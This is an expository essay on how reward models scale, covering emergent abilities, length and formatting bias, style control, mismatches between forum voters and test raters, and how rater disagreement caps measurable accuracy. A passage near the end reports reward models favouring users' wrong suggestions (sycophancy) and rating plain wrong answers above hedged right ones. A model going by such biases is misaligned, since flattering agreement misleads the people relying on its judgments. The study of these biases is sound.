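Suppose a model has to produce a five-digit sum. As models get larger, the chance of getting each digit right rises from 50% to 70% to 90%. If the digits are independent, the chance of getting all five right is the chance for one digit raised to the fifth power:

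| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all five right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |

An ability seems to appear suddenly when researchers count only perfect answers, even though the number of wrong digits falls steadily.

Schaeffer and colleagues found this effect in GPT-3's arithmetic, where jumps in accuracy became gradual improvements once they measured how far each answer was from the correct one. Testing on more questions also showed that smaller models that had seemed unable to do the sums sometimes got them right. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the emergent abilities earlier researchers had identified appeared under just two all-or-nothing measures.

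This objection applies only weakly to *WorldPM*. A reward model gives each response a single score, so it doesn't have to get a string of digits right. Accuracy does count each pair as simply right or wrong, so in the driving example it jumps when the penalty for the error passes 0.8 and the ranking flips. But Wang and colleagues measured scaling by BT loss, which changes smoothly, from 0.74 when the penalty is 0.7 to 0.64 when it is 0.9.

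Some thresholds also remain when the measure changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 language models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters. They compared each model's results on 12 test sets with its pretraining loss, which measures how well the model predicts the next token. On eight sets, results improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which contain exam questions and math word problems, models performed no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve.

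For the two exam sets, Du and colleagues repeated the analysis with continuous measures, including the Brier score (the squared error of a model's predicted probabilities), and still found the threshold. But the Brier score also improved above the threshold, where accuracy was still at chance. On a question with four options, a model that assigns 100% probability to a random option has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that assigns 25% to each option gets a better score, 0.75, though it is no better at identifying the answer. A continuous measure can therefore change when the ability does not, as may have happened with the 7B reward model's loss on GPQA.

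Du and colleagues also found that models of different sizes performed about equally well when they had the same pretraining loss, training data and design. If this carries over to reward models, the important threshold may be a level of pretraining loss, which a small model could reach with enough pretraining. Wang and colleagues do not report pretraining losses for their base models, so their results can't separate the effect of loss from the effect of parameter count.

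Schaeffer and colleagues warn that a change can look sharp because researchers have tested too few large models. This part of their argument is less well known, but it is a bigger problem for *WorldPM*, which left out the 14B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5. Gradual improvement from 7B upwards would look the same in its data as a jump at 50B.

Chance could also produce the appearance of a threshold. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, notes that repeating the same training with different random seeds can produce two distinct groups of models, those that acquire an ability and those that don't. Larger models may be more likely to acquire it, in which case the average over many runs would rise gradually with size. Wang and colleagues report only one run per size, so the 7B model's poor result may be due to chance.

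### Reward models of other sizes

The main independent evidence comes from reward models by Skywork AI, which Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. These models used 26 million curated preference pairs. *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision* lists their average scores on RewardBench 2:

| Base model family | Parameters | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 61.3% |
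| Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 68.2% |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 75.5% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 64.4% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 74.7% |

Average scores rise with model size in both families, with no obvious jump. Among the Qwen3 models, each doubling in size adds about five or six points. The averages cover six categories, including mathematics, factual accuracy and precise instruction following, so they could hide a sudden change in one category.

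All five models are smaller than the 7B model in *WorldPM*, and two are smaller than the 1.5B model that failed to improve on any objective test. The results aren't directly comparable, because the tests differ and Qwen3 is a newer family than Qwen2.5. Still, they make it unlikely that a reward model needs tens of billions of parameters to learn to recognise correct answers at all. A small model can learn a good deal with better labels or a better base model.

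Liu, Zeng and colleagues suspect that limited preference data is the main reason reward models perform poorly. Other reward models' scores are consistent with this. Skywork's 4B model beats every 7B model in the same list, none of which reaches 70%.

The base model matters too. Among the reward models trained on web text, the 3B Llama model scored only three points higher than the 1B version. A 3B Qwen model scored ten points higher than the 3B Llama model. The Qwen model had already been trained to follow instructions and the Llama model had not, which may account for some of the gap.

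### The sudden drop at 12.6 million pairs

A reward model of any size might also improve suddenly during training. The 72B model seemed to do so after about 12.6 million pairs, a little over four-fifths of the way through its run. Its training loss had been falling slowly, then dropped abruptly. At the same time, the gradients, which determine how each batch changes the model's weights, spiked and quickly settled.

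Wang and colleagues call this a "moment of epiphany". They interpret the spike as training reaching a steep route to a lower loss, and the drop as the model reaching a better solution. They infer that the model had learned a more general way of representing preferences, which might help it judge unfamiliar material.

The model saw each pair only once, so the drop can't be "grokking", in which a model that has memorised its training data suddenly learns the general rule behind it.

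A change in the mix of forum pairs could also have affected both the loss and the gradients, although this is less likely if the data were well shuffled. The paper shows the drop only for the 72B model. If the smaller models saw the pairs in the same order, a drop at the same point in their runs would suggest that the data caused it. The loss could also have dropped because the model became less overconfident, without ranking any more pairs correctly.

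Even if the model did learn something new, it may not have been about correctness, since the forum votes also reflect taste. Another experiment provides a rough check. Wang and colleagues saved copies of the 72B model after 5, 10 and 15 million pairs and fine-tuned each on curated labels. The drop occurred between the last two copies. Accuracy on PPE's correctness sets rose fairly consistently with more forum data, but the largest gain they point to had already appeared by 5 million pairs, and they don't mention a jump between 10 and 15 million.

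Fine-tuning may have hidden some of the difference between these copies. Even so, the 72B model had been improving on the objective tests long before the drop, so an "epiphany" isn't needed to explain those gains. A second run with the data in a different order would show whether the drop was a fluke. If it happened again, testing copies saved just before and after it would show which judgments had improved.

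### When length gives away the right answer

Accuracy on a checkable test can also rise because a model's taste in style has changed. In the clearest example, Wang and colleagues removed Claude 3 Haiku's answers from MBPP-Plus, PPE's programming set, because the correct ones were usually shorter. They measured this with the phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no variables, in this case whether an answer is the correct one of its pair and whether it is the longer one.

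This coefficient shows how well a judge could do by looking only at length. If the correct answer is equally likely to come first or second in a pair, and so is the longer one, the accuracy of always choosing the shorter answer is (1 − φ) / 2. The results for the four language models that wrote the answers are:

| Model that wrote the answers | Correlation between length and correctness (φ) | Accuracy of always choosing the shorter answer |
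|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | −0.619 | 81% |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.133 | 57% |
| Llama 3 8B | −0.115 | 56% |
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.047 | 48% |

This rule would be about as accurate on Claude 3 Haiku's answers as the best fine-tuned 72B model was on the remaining pairs (81.9%).

The WorldPM reward models relied less on length as they got larger and trained on more votes. On Claude 3 Haiku's answers, a declining preference for long responses would have looked like a growing understanding of Python. A study of scaling is therefore particularly at risk of confusing the two.

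Style also affects other checkable tests. A 7B model fine-tuned only on HelpSteer2 ranked 51.9% of RM-Bench's chat pairs correctly, barely better than chance. Correcting for length and formatting raised its accuracy to 78.3%. The model's scores evidently reflected many of the factual errors but gave too much weight to style.

The corrected figure may be too high, because Wang and colleagues chose the weights for length and formatting that best fitted the test's own labels. If the wrong answers in a set tend to be longer, those weights can help predict which answer is right. But on the objective and adversarial tests, the gap between corrected and uncorrected results stayed the same or narrowed during training, so style is unlikely to account for the overall improvement.

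Training data can contain similar giveaways. *RightDiff* (2026) describes a set of code pairs whose creators added bugs to programs and paired the broken versions with corrected ones. They also removed comments that mentioned the errors, so that a reward model would have to find the bugs in the code itself.

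## How training votes and test raters reward different things

The taste curves may be flat because the reward model learned preferences from StackExchange that differ from those the tests measured. Suppose someone asks how long to boil an egg. One response reads "Seven minutes for a soft yolk, ten for a hard one." Another gives the same times under three headings, with a bulleted list of egg sizes and a line about food safety. If forum voters tend to favour the short answer and a test's raters favour the longer one, a model that gets better at predicting forum votes will get worse at the test.

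This could happen with any quality on which the two groups differ, but Wang and colleagues examined only length and formatting, because a program can count them. If length and formatting explain the plateau, the reward model's preference for long, heavily formatted responses must have weakened during training, while the test raters still favoured them. Wang and colleagues measured the two separately.

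### How closely a reward model follows length

To see how much length influenced the reward model, Wang and colleagues used held-out StackExchange pairs and the phi coefficient (φ), as they also did for the programming set. Here one yes-or-no variable records whether the first response in a pair is the longer one, and the other records whether the model picks the first response:

$$\phi = \frac{n_{11}n_{00} - n_{10}n_{01}}{\sqrt{n_{1\cdot}\,n_{0\cdot}\,n_{\cdot 1}\,n_{\cdot 0}}}$$

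The counts n₁₁ and n₀₀ cover the pairs in which the model picks the longer response, whether it comes first or second, and n₁₀ and n₀₁ cover the pairs in which it picks the shorter one. The terms under the root are the totals for each value of each variable.

φ is 0 when length makes no difference and 1 when the model always picks the longer response. If the longer response comes first in half of 200 pairs, and raters pick it 60% of the time in either position, the four counts are 60, 60, 40 and 40, so φ is (3,600 − 1,600) / 10,000, or 0.2. A model that picks the longer response 75% of the time has a φ of 0.5.

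StackExchange voters slightly favour longer answers. The reward models favoured them more strongly, but their φ tended to fall as the models got larger and trained on more pairs. Formatting showed the same pattern more weakly. Wang and colleagues plot these values without listing them, so the exact size of the fall is hard to state.

They describe the models as over-relying on style, which is fair, but a poorly informed model can sometimes do best with a φ above the voters'. Suppose a model can tell only which of two answers is longer, and voters prefer the longer one 60% of the time. If the model always picks the longer answer, its φ is 1 and it is right 60% of the time. If it matches the voters' φ by picking the longer answer at random 60% of the time, it is right only 52% of the time. A model should therefore rely heavily on length until it finds better evidence.

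Wang and colleagues also split the held-out pairs by whether voters had preferred the longer or the shorter answer. Very early in training, the model ranked 82% of the longer-preferred pairs correctly but only 57% of the shorter-preferred ones. Accuracy on the first group then stayed about level, while accuracy on the second rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of training data. The model never relied on length alone, which would have given it 100% on one group and 0% on the other.

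These results fit the falling φ. The table assumes that voters prefer the longer answer in 60% of pairs and that it comes first in 50%. The 82% and 57% are real, but the 70% is made up to represent a later stage.

| Stage | Accuracy, longer preferred | Accuracy, shorter preferred | Overall accuracy | How often the model picks the longer answer | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 82% | 57% | 72.0% | 66.4% | 0.33 |
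| Later | 82% | 70% | 77.2% | 61.2% | 0.22 |

After the opening stage, the model mostly learned when a shorter answer should beat a longer one. This could make it less accurate on a test whose raters like long answers more than StackExchange voters do.

As the model scales up, it moves closer to the habits of StackExchange voters. Wang and colleagues describe this as becoming more "style-neutral", but the voters are not neutral. A model that predicted their votes perfectly would favour longer answers as often as they do.

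### How style control works

To find out whether the test raters favoured length, Wang and colleagues adapted style control, a method from Chatbot Arena. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang had developed it in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* to estimate how much of a chatbot's ranking came from presentation. When they corrected for style, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially.

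The method counts four features of each response: its length in tokens, and its numbers of lists, headers and bold elements. For each feature, it divides the difference between the two responses by their sum. Responses of 20 and 40 tokens therefore differ by a third, while responses of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 0.02. Wang and colleagues combine these differences with the reward model's scores:

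$$R = \alpha D + \beta Z$$

D is the first response's score minus the second's, and Z holds the four style differences after a final rescaling. Wang and colleagues fit the weight α and the four weights in β to minimize BT loss on the test's own labels. For the uncontrolled comparison, they set β to zero and fit only α.

Suppose the short answer about eggs has 20 tokens and the long one 40, and the reward model scores the short one 0.5 higher. With α equal to 1 and no style control, the short answer has a 62% predicted chance of winning. Suppose also that the raters in this test prefer longer answers, and the program gives length a weight of 1.2. If we leave out the rescaling, R becomes 0.5 − 1.2 × ⅓, or 0.1, and the short answer's predicted chance drops to 52%.

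Style control leaves the raters' preference for length in the labels and adds a weighted length term to the reward model's prediction, so the model isn't penalized for lacking that preference. If the model rewards length more than the raters do, the weight can be negative, which removes some of the excess. The gap between the controlled and uncontrolled losses therefore measures how far the model and the raters differ on style.

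The weight α also corrects for overconfidence. If a model is right 70% of the time with a margin of 3 on every pair, an α of 0.28 would shrink the margins to about 0.85, where the loss is lowest. Wang and colleagues say in a footnote that they still fit α when β is zero, which is why the losses in this comparison are lower than those in the main scaling curves.

Margins that are too wide overall therefore can't explain a curve that stays flat in the style-control comparison. But a single α multiplies every margin by the same number, so it can't fully correct a model that is, for example, overconfident on requests for poems and underconfident on requests for advice.

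### How much of the plateau style explains

On the Chatbot Arena votes and GPT-4's choices in RMB, the gap between results with and without controls for length and formatting widened as the reward models grew and trained on more pairs. The gap should widen if a reward model gives less and less credit for length while the raters still favor longer responses. It did not widen on the objective and adversarial tests. When Wang and colleagues controlled for length and formatting separately, length had a larger effect than formatting.

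Their fine-tuning results give a sense of how large the effect is. The table shows the percentage of Chatbot Arena votes that four reward models predicted correctly after fine-tuning on HelpSteer2:

| Reward model | Without style control | With style control |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, HelpSteer2 only | 62.1 | 63.3 |
| 72B, HelpSteer2 only | 62.2 | 64.8 |
| 7B, forum votes first | 63.8 | 64.9 |
| 72B, forum votes first | 65.5 | 66.7 |

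Without forum votes, controlling for style widens the 72B model's lead over the 7B model from 0.2 to 1.4 points, so style had hidden a small benefit of size. With forum votes, the lead is about 1.7 points with or without that control.

With style control, the 72B model in the scaling runs came out ahead on the sets with human labels but was still slightly behind on GPT-4's choices. The loss still did not fall with more training data. Wang and colleagues call this an open question and suspect that forum voters and test raters also disagree about qualities other than style.

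HelpSteer2 is the hardest case for the style explanation, because the loss is flat even though style control barely changes the results. Wang and colleagues suggest that careful quality control made the dataset's labels less sensitive to style, which fits the very weak link between its helpfulness and verbosity ratings. With so weak a preference for length in the labels, a conflict over length can't be what stopped the reward model from improving.

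Four features may also be too few. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the method to include a response's emoji count and its emotional tone, on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also treats the number of paragraphs and exclamation marks as sources of bias. Features like these could explain some of the conflict that remains in the WorldPM results, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for emotional or cultural preferences.

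The correction can also remove some of the effect of quality. Li and colleagues warn that a step-by-step explanation may make an answer both longer and better. If raters prefer the answer because it is better, the regression can still attribute their preference to its length. Votes on existing answers cannot separate the two effects, so Li and colleagues proposed randomised trials.

### Two AI judges and the value of a short answer

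Wang and colleagues also tested taste indirectly by having the reward models choose responses. They had a 7B Qwen chat model write 256 responses to each prompt in two benchmarks, Arena Hard and AlpacaEval. Saved copies of the 7B and 72B reward models each picked the best response, and a language model judged the picks. With more training, the reward models picked shorter responses on both benchmarks, and the 72B model's picks were shorter than the 7B model's.

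On Arena Hard, results kept improving until about 10 million pairs, and the 72B model did much better than the 7B model with or without style control. On AlpacaEval, the 72B model's picks were best after only 0.6 million pairs, about 60 steps into the run, when the learning rate was still rising. AlpacaEval's uncorrected scores closely followed response length, and the difference between the two model sizes was clear only in the length-corrected scores.

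The judges had different instructions. Arena Hard's judge is told to consider whether each answer is helpful, relevant and concise, with "concise" defined as clear and not excessive. AlpacaEval's judge is told to select the best output "from a human perspective", with no mention of length. Wang and colleagues conclude that the reward model was learning to prefer concise answers and that only Arena Hard rewarded this.

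A reward model can therefore seem to stall early or improve for most of its training, depending on who judges its picks. Conciseness may be only part of the reason, because Arena Hard's judge must also write its own answer first, compare both responses with it and correct any mistakes. The 72B model was getting better at recognising correct answers throughout this period, so part of its improvement on Arena Hard may come from correctness rather than taste. Repeating the test without the word "concise" in the judge's instructions would help separate the effect of conciseness from that of correctness.

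Neither judge is a reliable proxy for what people want. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) compared language-model judges' preferences with more concrete measures of how well models behave and found no correlation. A reward model that falls behind on AlpacaEval may be failing to learn either human taste or just one judge's preference for long answers.

### Whether the plateau comes from taste or from StackExchange

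If the problem is a mismatch between voters and raters, changing the voters should change the results. Wang and colleagues tried this on a small scale before choosing their training data. They trained a 7B model on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums and measured the percentage of pairs it ranked correctly:

| Training forum | Chatbot Arena votes | PPE's correctness sets | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
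| Quora | 60.2 | 57.7 | 69.0 |
| Reddit | 55.1 | 59.4 | 77.0 |
| StackExchange | 62.8 | 62.1 | 84.4 |

StackExchange did best on Arena votes, the correctness sets and RewardBench. Quora was five points better than Reddit at predicting Arena votes, but Reddit was better on the other two. So the forum whose votes are better for learning correctness can be worse for learning taste. Scores on Arena votes differed by up to 7.7 points across the three forums, so the source of the training votes matters. In the scaling runs, by contrast, the 7B and 72B models hardly differed on taste before style control.

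Models trained on different groups of StackExchange sites, or on different ranges of vote margin, all agreed with between 62.3% and 63.3% of Arena votes. The test has at most 16,038 votes, so chance could account for differences of about half a point. The model learned no more about taste from answers that won by eleven or more votes than from answers that won by one or two, which suggests that noisy labels were not the main obstacle.

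More likely, StackExchange voters have fairly consistent preferences, which a 7B model can learn and which match about 63% of Arena votes. Wang and colleagues got a higher match, 65.5%, when they trained the same 7B base model on RLHFlow, which has about as many pairs as the forum samples. Athene-70B, another group's reward model, reached 66.4%. At least part of the plateau therefore comes from using StackExchange as training data.

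But a better source does not increase the benefit of a larger model by much. With RLHFlow, going from 7B to 72B added 2.1 points on Arena votes, from 65.5% to 67.6%, compared with 11.0 points on MMLU-Pro. This is the best evidence in *WorldPM* that the split between taste and correctness extends beyond one forum. *WorldPM* does not show whether the same is true when the amount of data increases, because Wang and colleagues ran the 15-million-pair experiment only on StackExchange. More votes from a forum for fiction or jokes might keep improving a model's taste after 3 million pairs.

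Selecting better votes didn't help much either. Wang and colleagues scored the forum pairs with an earlier Qwen reward model, then removed those it ranked differently from the voters. For Quora, this raised accuracy by 2.0 points on Arena votes and 5.2 on the correctness sets. For StackExchange, the gains were 0.7 and 2.0 points. They also filtered a larger StackExchange sample with Athene-70B. The model trained on the remaining pairs scored 63.7% on Arena votes, compared with 63.1% without filtering and 66.4% for Athene itself. Filtering forum votes apparently couldn't pass on most of what Athene had learned about taste from other data.

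Wang and colleagues also trained models on only the pairs that the Qwen filter would have removed. These models agreed with 37% to 38% of Arena votes, so reversing their choices would have matched about 62%. Wang and colleagues infer that the removed votes are as informative as the rest but express opposite preferences, and that developers should treat such contradictions as real differences between people.

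The result doesn't establish that. Every removed pair has a label opposite to the filter's choice, so a model trained on those pairs learns to reverse the filter's preferences. This would happen even if every removed vote were a mistake. The models also ranked only 35% to 36% of the pairs in PPE's correctness sets correctly, and there the reversed preference is wrong. The experiment does show that selecting votes with one reward model can be enough to transfer its preferences to another.

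### Biases in current reward models

Newer reward models still have trouble with length, and some now err in the opposite direction. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including the one then leading the RewardBench 2 ranking. For each school mathematics problem, they prepared a wrong answer, a correct one of similar length and a padded version of the correct one. The padded answers averaged 477 words, compared with 171 for the original correct answers and 184 for the wrong ones.

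A reward model that scored answers only on correctness would choose the right answer over the wrong one just as often with the padding as without it. An older OpenAssistant model, released in 2023, did no better than chance on the original answers but often chose the padded ones. Several of the newer models were more likely to choose the wrong answer when the right one was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this can create a preference for short ones. This supports the idea that a reward model's treatment of length depends more on its training data than on a general tendency to favour long text.

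The five models also penalized hedging. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it included the hedge. WorldPM's style control would miss this effect almost entirely, because the phrase adds only a few tokens and no formatting.

Two of the models, with 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters, come from the same Qwen3 family and Skywork training process, so their results allow a small comparison by size on two other biases. To test for sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer and added a wrong suggestion to the user's message. The smaller model favoured the wrong suggestion 43% of the time, and the larger model did so 24% of the time.

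The other bias concerns the writing styles of particular language models. Fein and colleagues measured how much more probable a response was under one language model than under a panel of others, then correlated this with the reward model's scores. The average correlation strength was 0.12 for the smaller reward model and 0.09 for the larger. Each of the five reward models had correlations between 0.2 and 0.4 in strength with at least some individual language models. The larger model was thus much better at resisting a false claim but only slightly less biased by style. This resembles the WorldPM split, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

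Some of these biases are easy to reduce after training. Fein and colleagues found the direction in a reward model's internal state that corresponds to length and removed it. This reduced the length bias, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The same technique worked for hedging but failed for sycophancy, because it could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems.

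*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tests taste more directly, using Chatbot Arena pairs in which voters preferred the shorter response even though it had no more formatting than the other. Five existing reward models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, ranked between 20% and 51% of these pairs correctly. The scores are low partly because of how the pairs were selected, since any model that favors longer responses will do badly on them. The results also show that Arena voters often choose the plainer answer, so a reward model can't match them just by learning to favor length.

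Adjusting only the final layer of one 7B model raised its accuracy on these pairs from 20.3% to 56.1%. The earlier layers evidently held enough information to identify many of the winning answers, but the final layer gave too much weight to superficial qualities. The adjustment could make the model worse on pairs where voters preferred the longer answer, so Liu, Miao and colleagues limited how much accuracy the model could lose on ordinary preference pairs.

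Correcting one bias can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3B policy with a Skywork reward model and subtracted a length penalty from the reward model's scores. The policy's responses got shorter but also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels. Length was correlated with other qualities that raised the reward model's scores, and style control has the same problem when it treats length as separate from the rest of an answer.

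## How disagreement between raters limits measurable accuracy

Much of the plateau on taste tests remains after correcting for length and formatting. In *WorldPM*, Wang and colleagues suggest that disagreement between raters may be another cause. Suppose a user wants a name for a bakery, and seven people in ten prefer "Rise and Shine" to "Crumb". If the test's label comes from one person, a reward model that picks the more popular name will still be marked wrong three times in ten.

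### The arithmetic of a label ceiling

Let q be the share of raters who side with the majority on a pair, and let a be the rate at which a reward model picks the majority's choice. The model matches the label when it and the rater both side with the majority or both side with the minority. If the model's errors are independent of the rater's, its measured accuracy is

$$m = qa + (1-q)(1-a)$$

A model that always picks the majority's choice scores q, the label ceiling. No model given only the prompt and the responses can beat this ceiling on average. Below it, each one-point increase in a raises measured accuracy by only 2q − 1 points, or 0.4 points when q is 0.70.

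BT loss has a floor for the same reason. The loss is lowest when the model gives the majority's choice a probability of q, and it then equals −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q), the entropy of q.

The table compares the bakery test with a checkable test in which 2% of the labels are wrong. The middle row shows the bakery test with each label decided by a vote of three raters.

| Test labels | Measured accuracy when a is 80% | Measured accuracy when a is 90% | Label ceiling | Loss floor |
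|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater, q = 0.70 | 62.0% | 66.0% | 70.0% | 0.611 |
| Majority of three raters, q = 0.70 | 67.0% | 72.7% | 78.4% | 0.522 |
| One rater, q = 0.98 | 78.8% | 88.4% | 98.0% | 0.098 |

The same improvement in the model adds 4 points on the bakery test and 9.6 on the checkable one. The difference in loss is proportionally larger. For a calibrated model that is equally confident on every pair, loss falls by about 0.02 on the bakery test and 0.16 on the checkable one. Because *WorldPM* plots loss, slow progress on taste could look much like no progress.

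Using three raters helps because the view most customers hold wins the vote whenever at least two raters share it, which happens 78.4% of the time. Five raters would raise the ceiling to 83.7%. But voting changes the test from measuring one person's choice to measuring the most popular choice, and three customers in ten would still prefer "Crumb".

Real tests mix easy pairs with contested ones, so the accuracy ceiling for a test is the average of q across its pairs. Here q is the share of raters who prefer the more popular response in a pair. When raters split evenly, the model's expected accuracy on that pair is 50% whichever response it picks.

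### How often raters agree

Chatbot Arena's votes don't measure q directly, because only the person who wrote a prompt votes on its answers. Researchers have instead asked several people to judge the same pairs and counted how often two of them agree. That figure is usually lower than q. If 90% of raters side with the majority, two random raters agree 82% of the time, because both are in the majority 81% of the time and both are in the minority 1% of the time. A model that always picked the majority's choice would match 90% of the labels, so it would agree with people more often than they agree with each other.

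When two raters agree at rate A, the average q lies between A and (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2. It equals A if raters are either unanimous or evenly split on every pair, and it equals the upper limit if they split in the same proportion on every pair.

*Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) hypothesized that agreement between annotators is roughly an upper bound on a classifier's performance. GPT-4 exceeded that bound in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), in which 58 expert-level labellers, mostly graduate students, compared six models' answers to 80 two-part questions. On the first part of each question, excluding ties, two labellers agreed 81% of the time and GPT-4 agreed with the labellers 85% of the time. With ties counted as a third verdict, the figures were 63% and 66%. Dropping ties removed about a third of the comparisons between labellers, presumably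 many of the closest ones. PPE also excludes ties, so its ceiling applies only to people who had a clear preference.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, reports that its training labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A 6-billion-parameter reward model predicted their choices with 72.4% accuracy. The highest accuracy a model could reach in predicting these choices lies somewhere between 73% and 84%, so the reward model may still have had room to improve.

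For Chatbot Arena, Chiang and colleagues had graduate students relabel a random sample of votes and check the facts with a search engine, at three to five minutes per comparison. The answers came from GPT-4-Turbo and one of two weaker models. The table gives these experts' agreement alongside the other results, with the ceilings calculated from the formula above:

| Raters | Two raters agree | Label ceiling | Automated judge agrees with raters |
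|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench labellers, ties dropped | 81% | 81–89% | 85% (GPT-4) |
| InstructGPT training labellers | 72.6% | 73–84% | 72.4% (reward model) |
| Arena experts, GPT-4-Turbo against Llama-2-13B | 89.8% | 90–95% | 79–81% (GPT-4) |
| Arena experts, GPT-4-Turbo against GPT-3.5-Turbo | 79.4% | 79–88% | 76–79% (GPT-4) |

Agreement depends heavily on which models a test compares. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's agreement with people ranged from about 70% when two models were closely matched to nearly 100% when one was much better. This helps explain why GPT-4 matched 87% of untied Arena votes in the 2023 study, while the reward models in *WorldPM* match less than 70% of the Arena votes in PPE. Many of the 2023 votes compared models of very unequal quality, including some as weak as Dolly-12B. Hard cases could also drop out, because GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders and the researchers treated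 inconsistent verdicts as ties. Only 1,944 of 3,066 comparisons remained after they excluded ties.

So neither 87% nor the experts' 90% is a good estimate of the ceiling for PPE. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* notes that Chatbot Arena also changes how often it shows each model as it adds new ones and retires old ones. A ceiling measured on one year's votes may therefore not apply to the next year's.

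### Careless votes and lasting differences

The formula gives the same ceiling whatever the cause of disagreement. If everyone prefers "Rise and Shine" but 30% of votes are slips, a test with one anonymous label per pair has a ceiling of 70%. The ceiling is also 70% if everyone votes without error but 30% of people really do prefer "Crumb". Asking everyone twice would distinguish the two cases, because people would repeat their own vote only 58% of the time in the first case and always in the second.

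The 2016 Twitter study ran this kind of check on judgments of whether tweets were positive, neutral or negative. It covered 13 languages and four further datasets. Annotators agreed with themselves more than with each other in every dataset but one, which contained many low-quality annotations. So some of the disagreement between annotators was persistent, though judging the mood of a tweet is a different task from choosing between two chatbot answers.

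Chiang and colleagues attribute most disagreement between their experts to prompts with no right answer. They attribute most of the additional disagreement between experts and the crowd to voters' mistakes, such as missed factual errors, but their numbers support this second claim in only one of the two model comparisons. When the weaker model was Llama-2-13B, the experts agreed with each other 89.8% of the time and with the crowd about 75% of the time. When it was GPT-3.5-Turbo, the figures were 79.4% and about 78%, so there was little additional disagreement to attribute to voters' mistakes.

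Better procedures can raise agreement between raters. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang and colleagues at Nvidia measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalises large gaps in ratings more than small ones. For helpfulness, kappa rose from 0.465 in the initial collection to 0.706 after they clarified the guidelines and tightened quality control, and to 0.791 after they dropped the most contested tenth of the samples. Kappa isn't a percentage of raters, so it can't be used as q. The team acknowledges that some of the remaining differences came from personal preference rather than misunderstanding, so dropping the contested samples probably removed real differences in taste along with mistakes.

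In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) analyzed the individual HelpSteer2 ratings, including those Nvidia had filtered out. They also analyzed MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each. They called a pair "diverging" if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of MultiPref pairs diverge.

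They then read samples of these pairs and sorted the disagreements by cause. A pair can have several causes, and the table lists the main ones:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| How long or detailed the response is | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Factual or other errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
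| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

At most a quarter of the disagreements involve errors, the category where carelessness is most likely to matter. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than noise. The evidence is fairly weak, because the researchers inferred the causes from the responses, and when three of them classified the same 50 pairs from each dataset, they agreed only moderately (kappa of about 0.6). But it suggests that paying for more careful raters would remove only part of the disagreement.

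The prominence of length is also hard to explain simply as a style mismatch in which test raters as a group prefer longer answers than forum voters do, because raters within the same group disagree about length too. A single length correction fitted to the whole test can account for the group's average preference, but not for how individual raters differ from it.

### Predicting the disagreement itself

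A reward model should give the two names in the bakery question similar scores, but Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models often score divisive pairs far apart. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to predict average HelpSteer2 ratings on a five-point scale. When some annotators strongly preferred one response and some strongly preferred the other, the model's scores for the two differed by 1.34 points on average, nearly as much as the 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner. The gap was 0.86 when most annotators called the pair a tie.

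As an alternative, Zhang and colleagues trained a model that outputs a mean score and a variance for each response. A response that some people love and others hate should get a high variance. They used AUROC to measure how well each model identified strongly divisive pairs. AUROC is the probability that a model rates a random divisive pair as more divisive than a random pair that annotators agreed on, so guessing gives 0.5. Accuracy here is the share of individual annotators' choices the model matched.

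| Reward model (8B) | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, trained on majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Mean and variance, trained on all labels | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |

The new model was better at spotting pairs that divide raters but no more accurate, as expected given the ceiling that disagreement puts on accuracy. Even if we know that 30% of people prefer "Crumb", we can't tell whether the next label will come from one of them.

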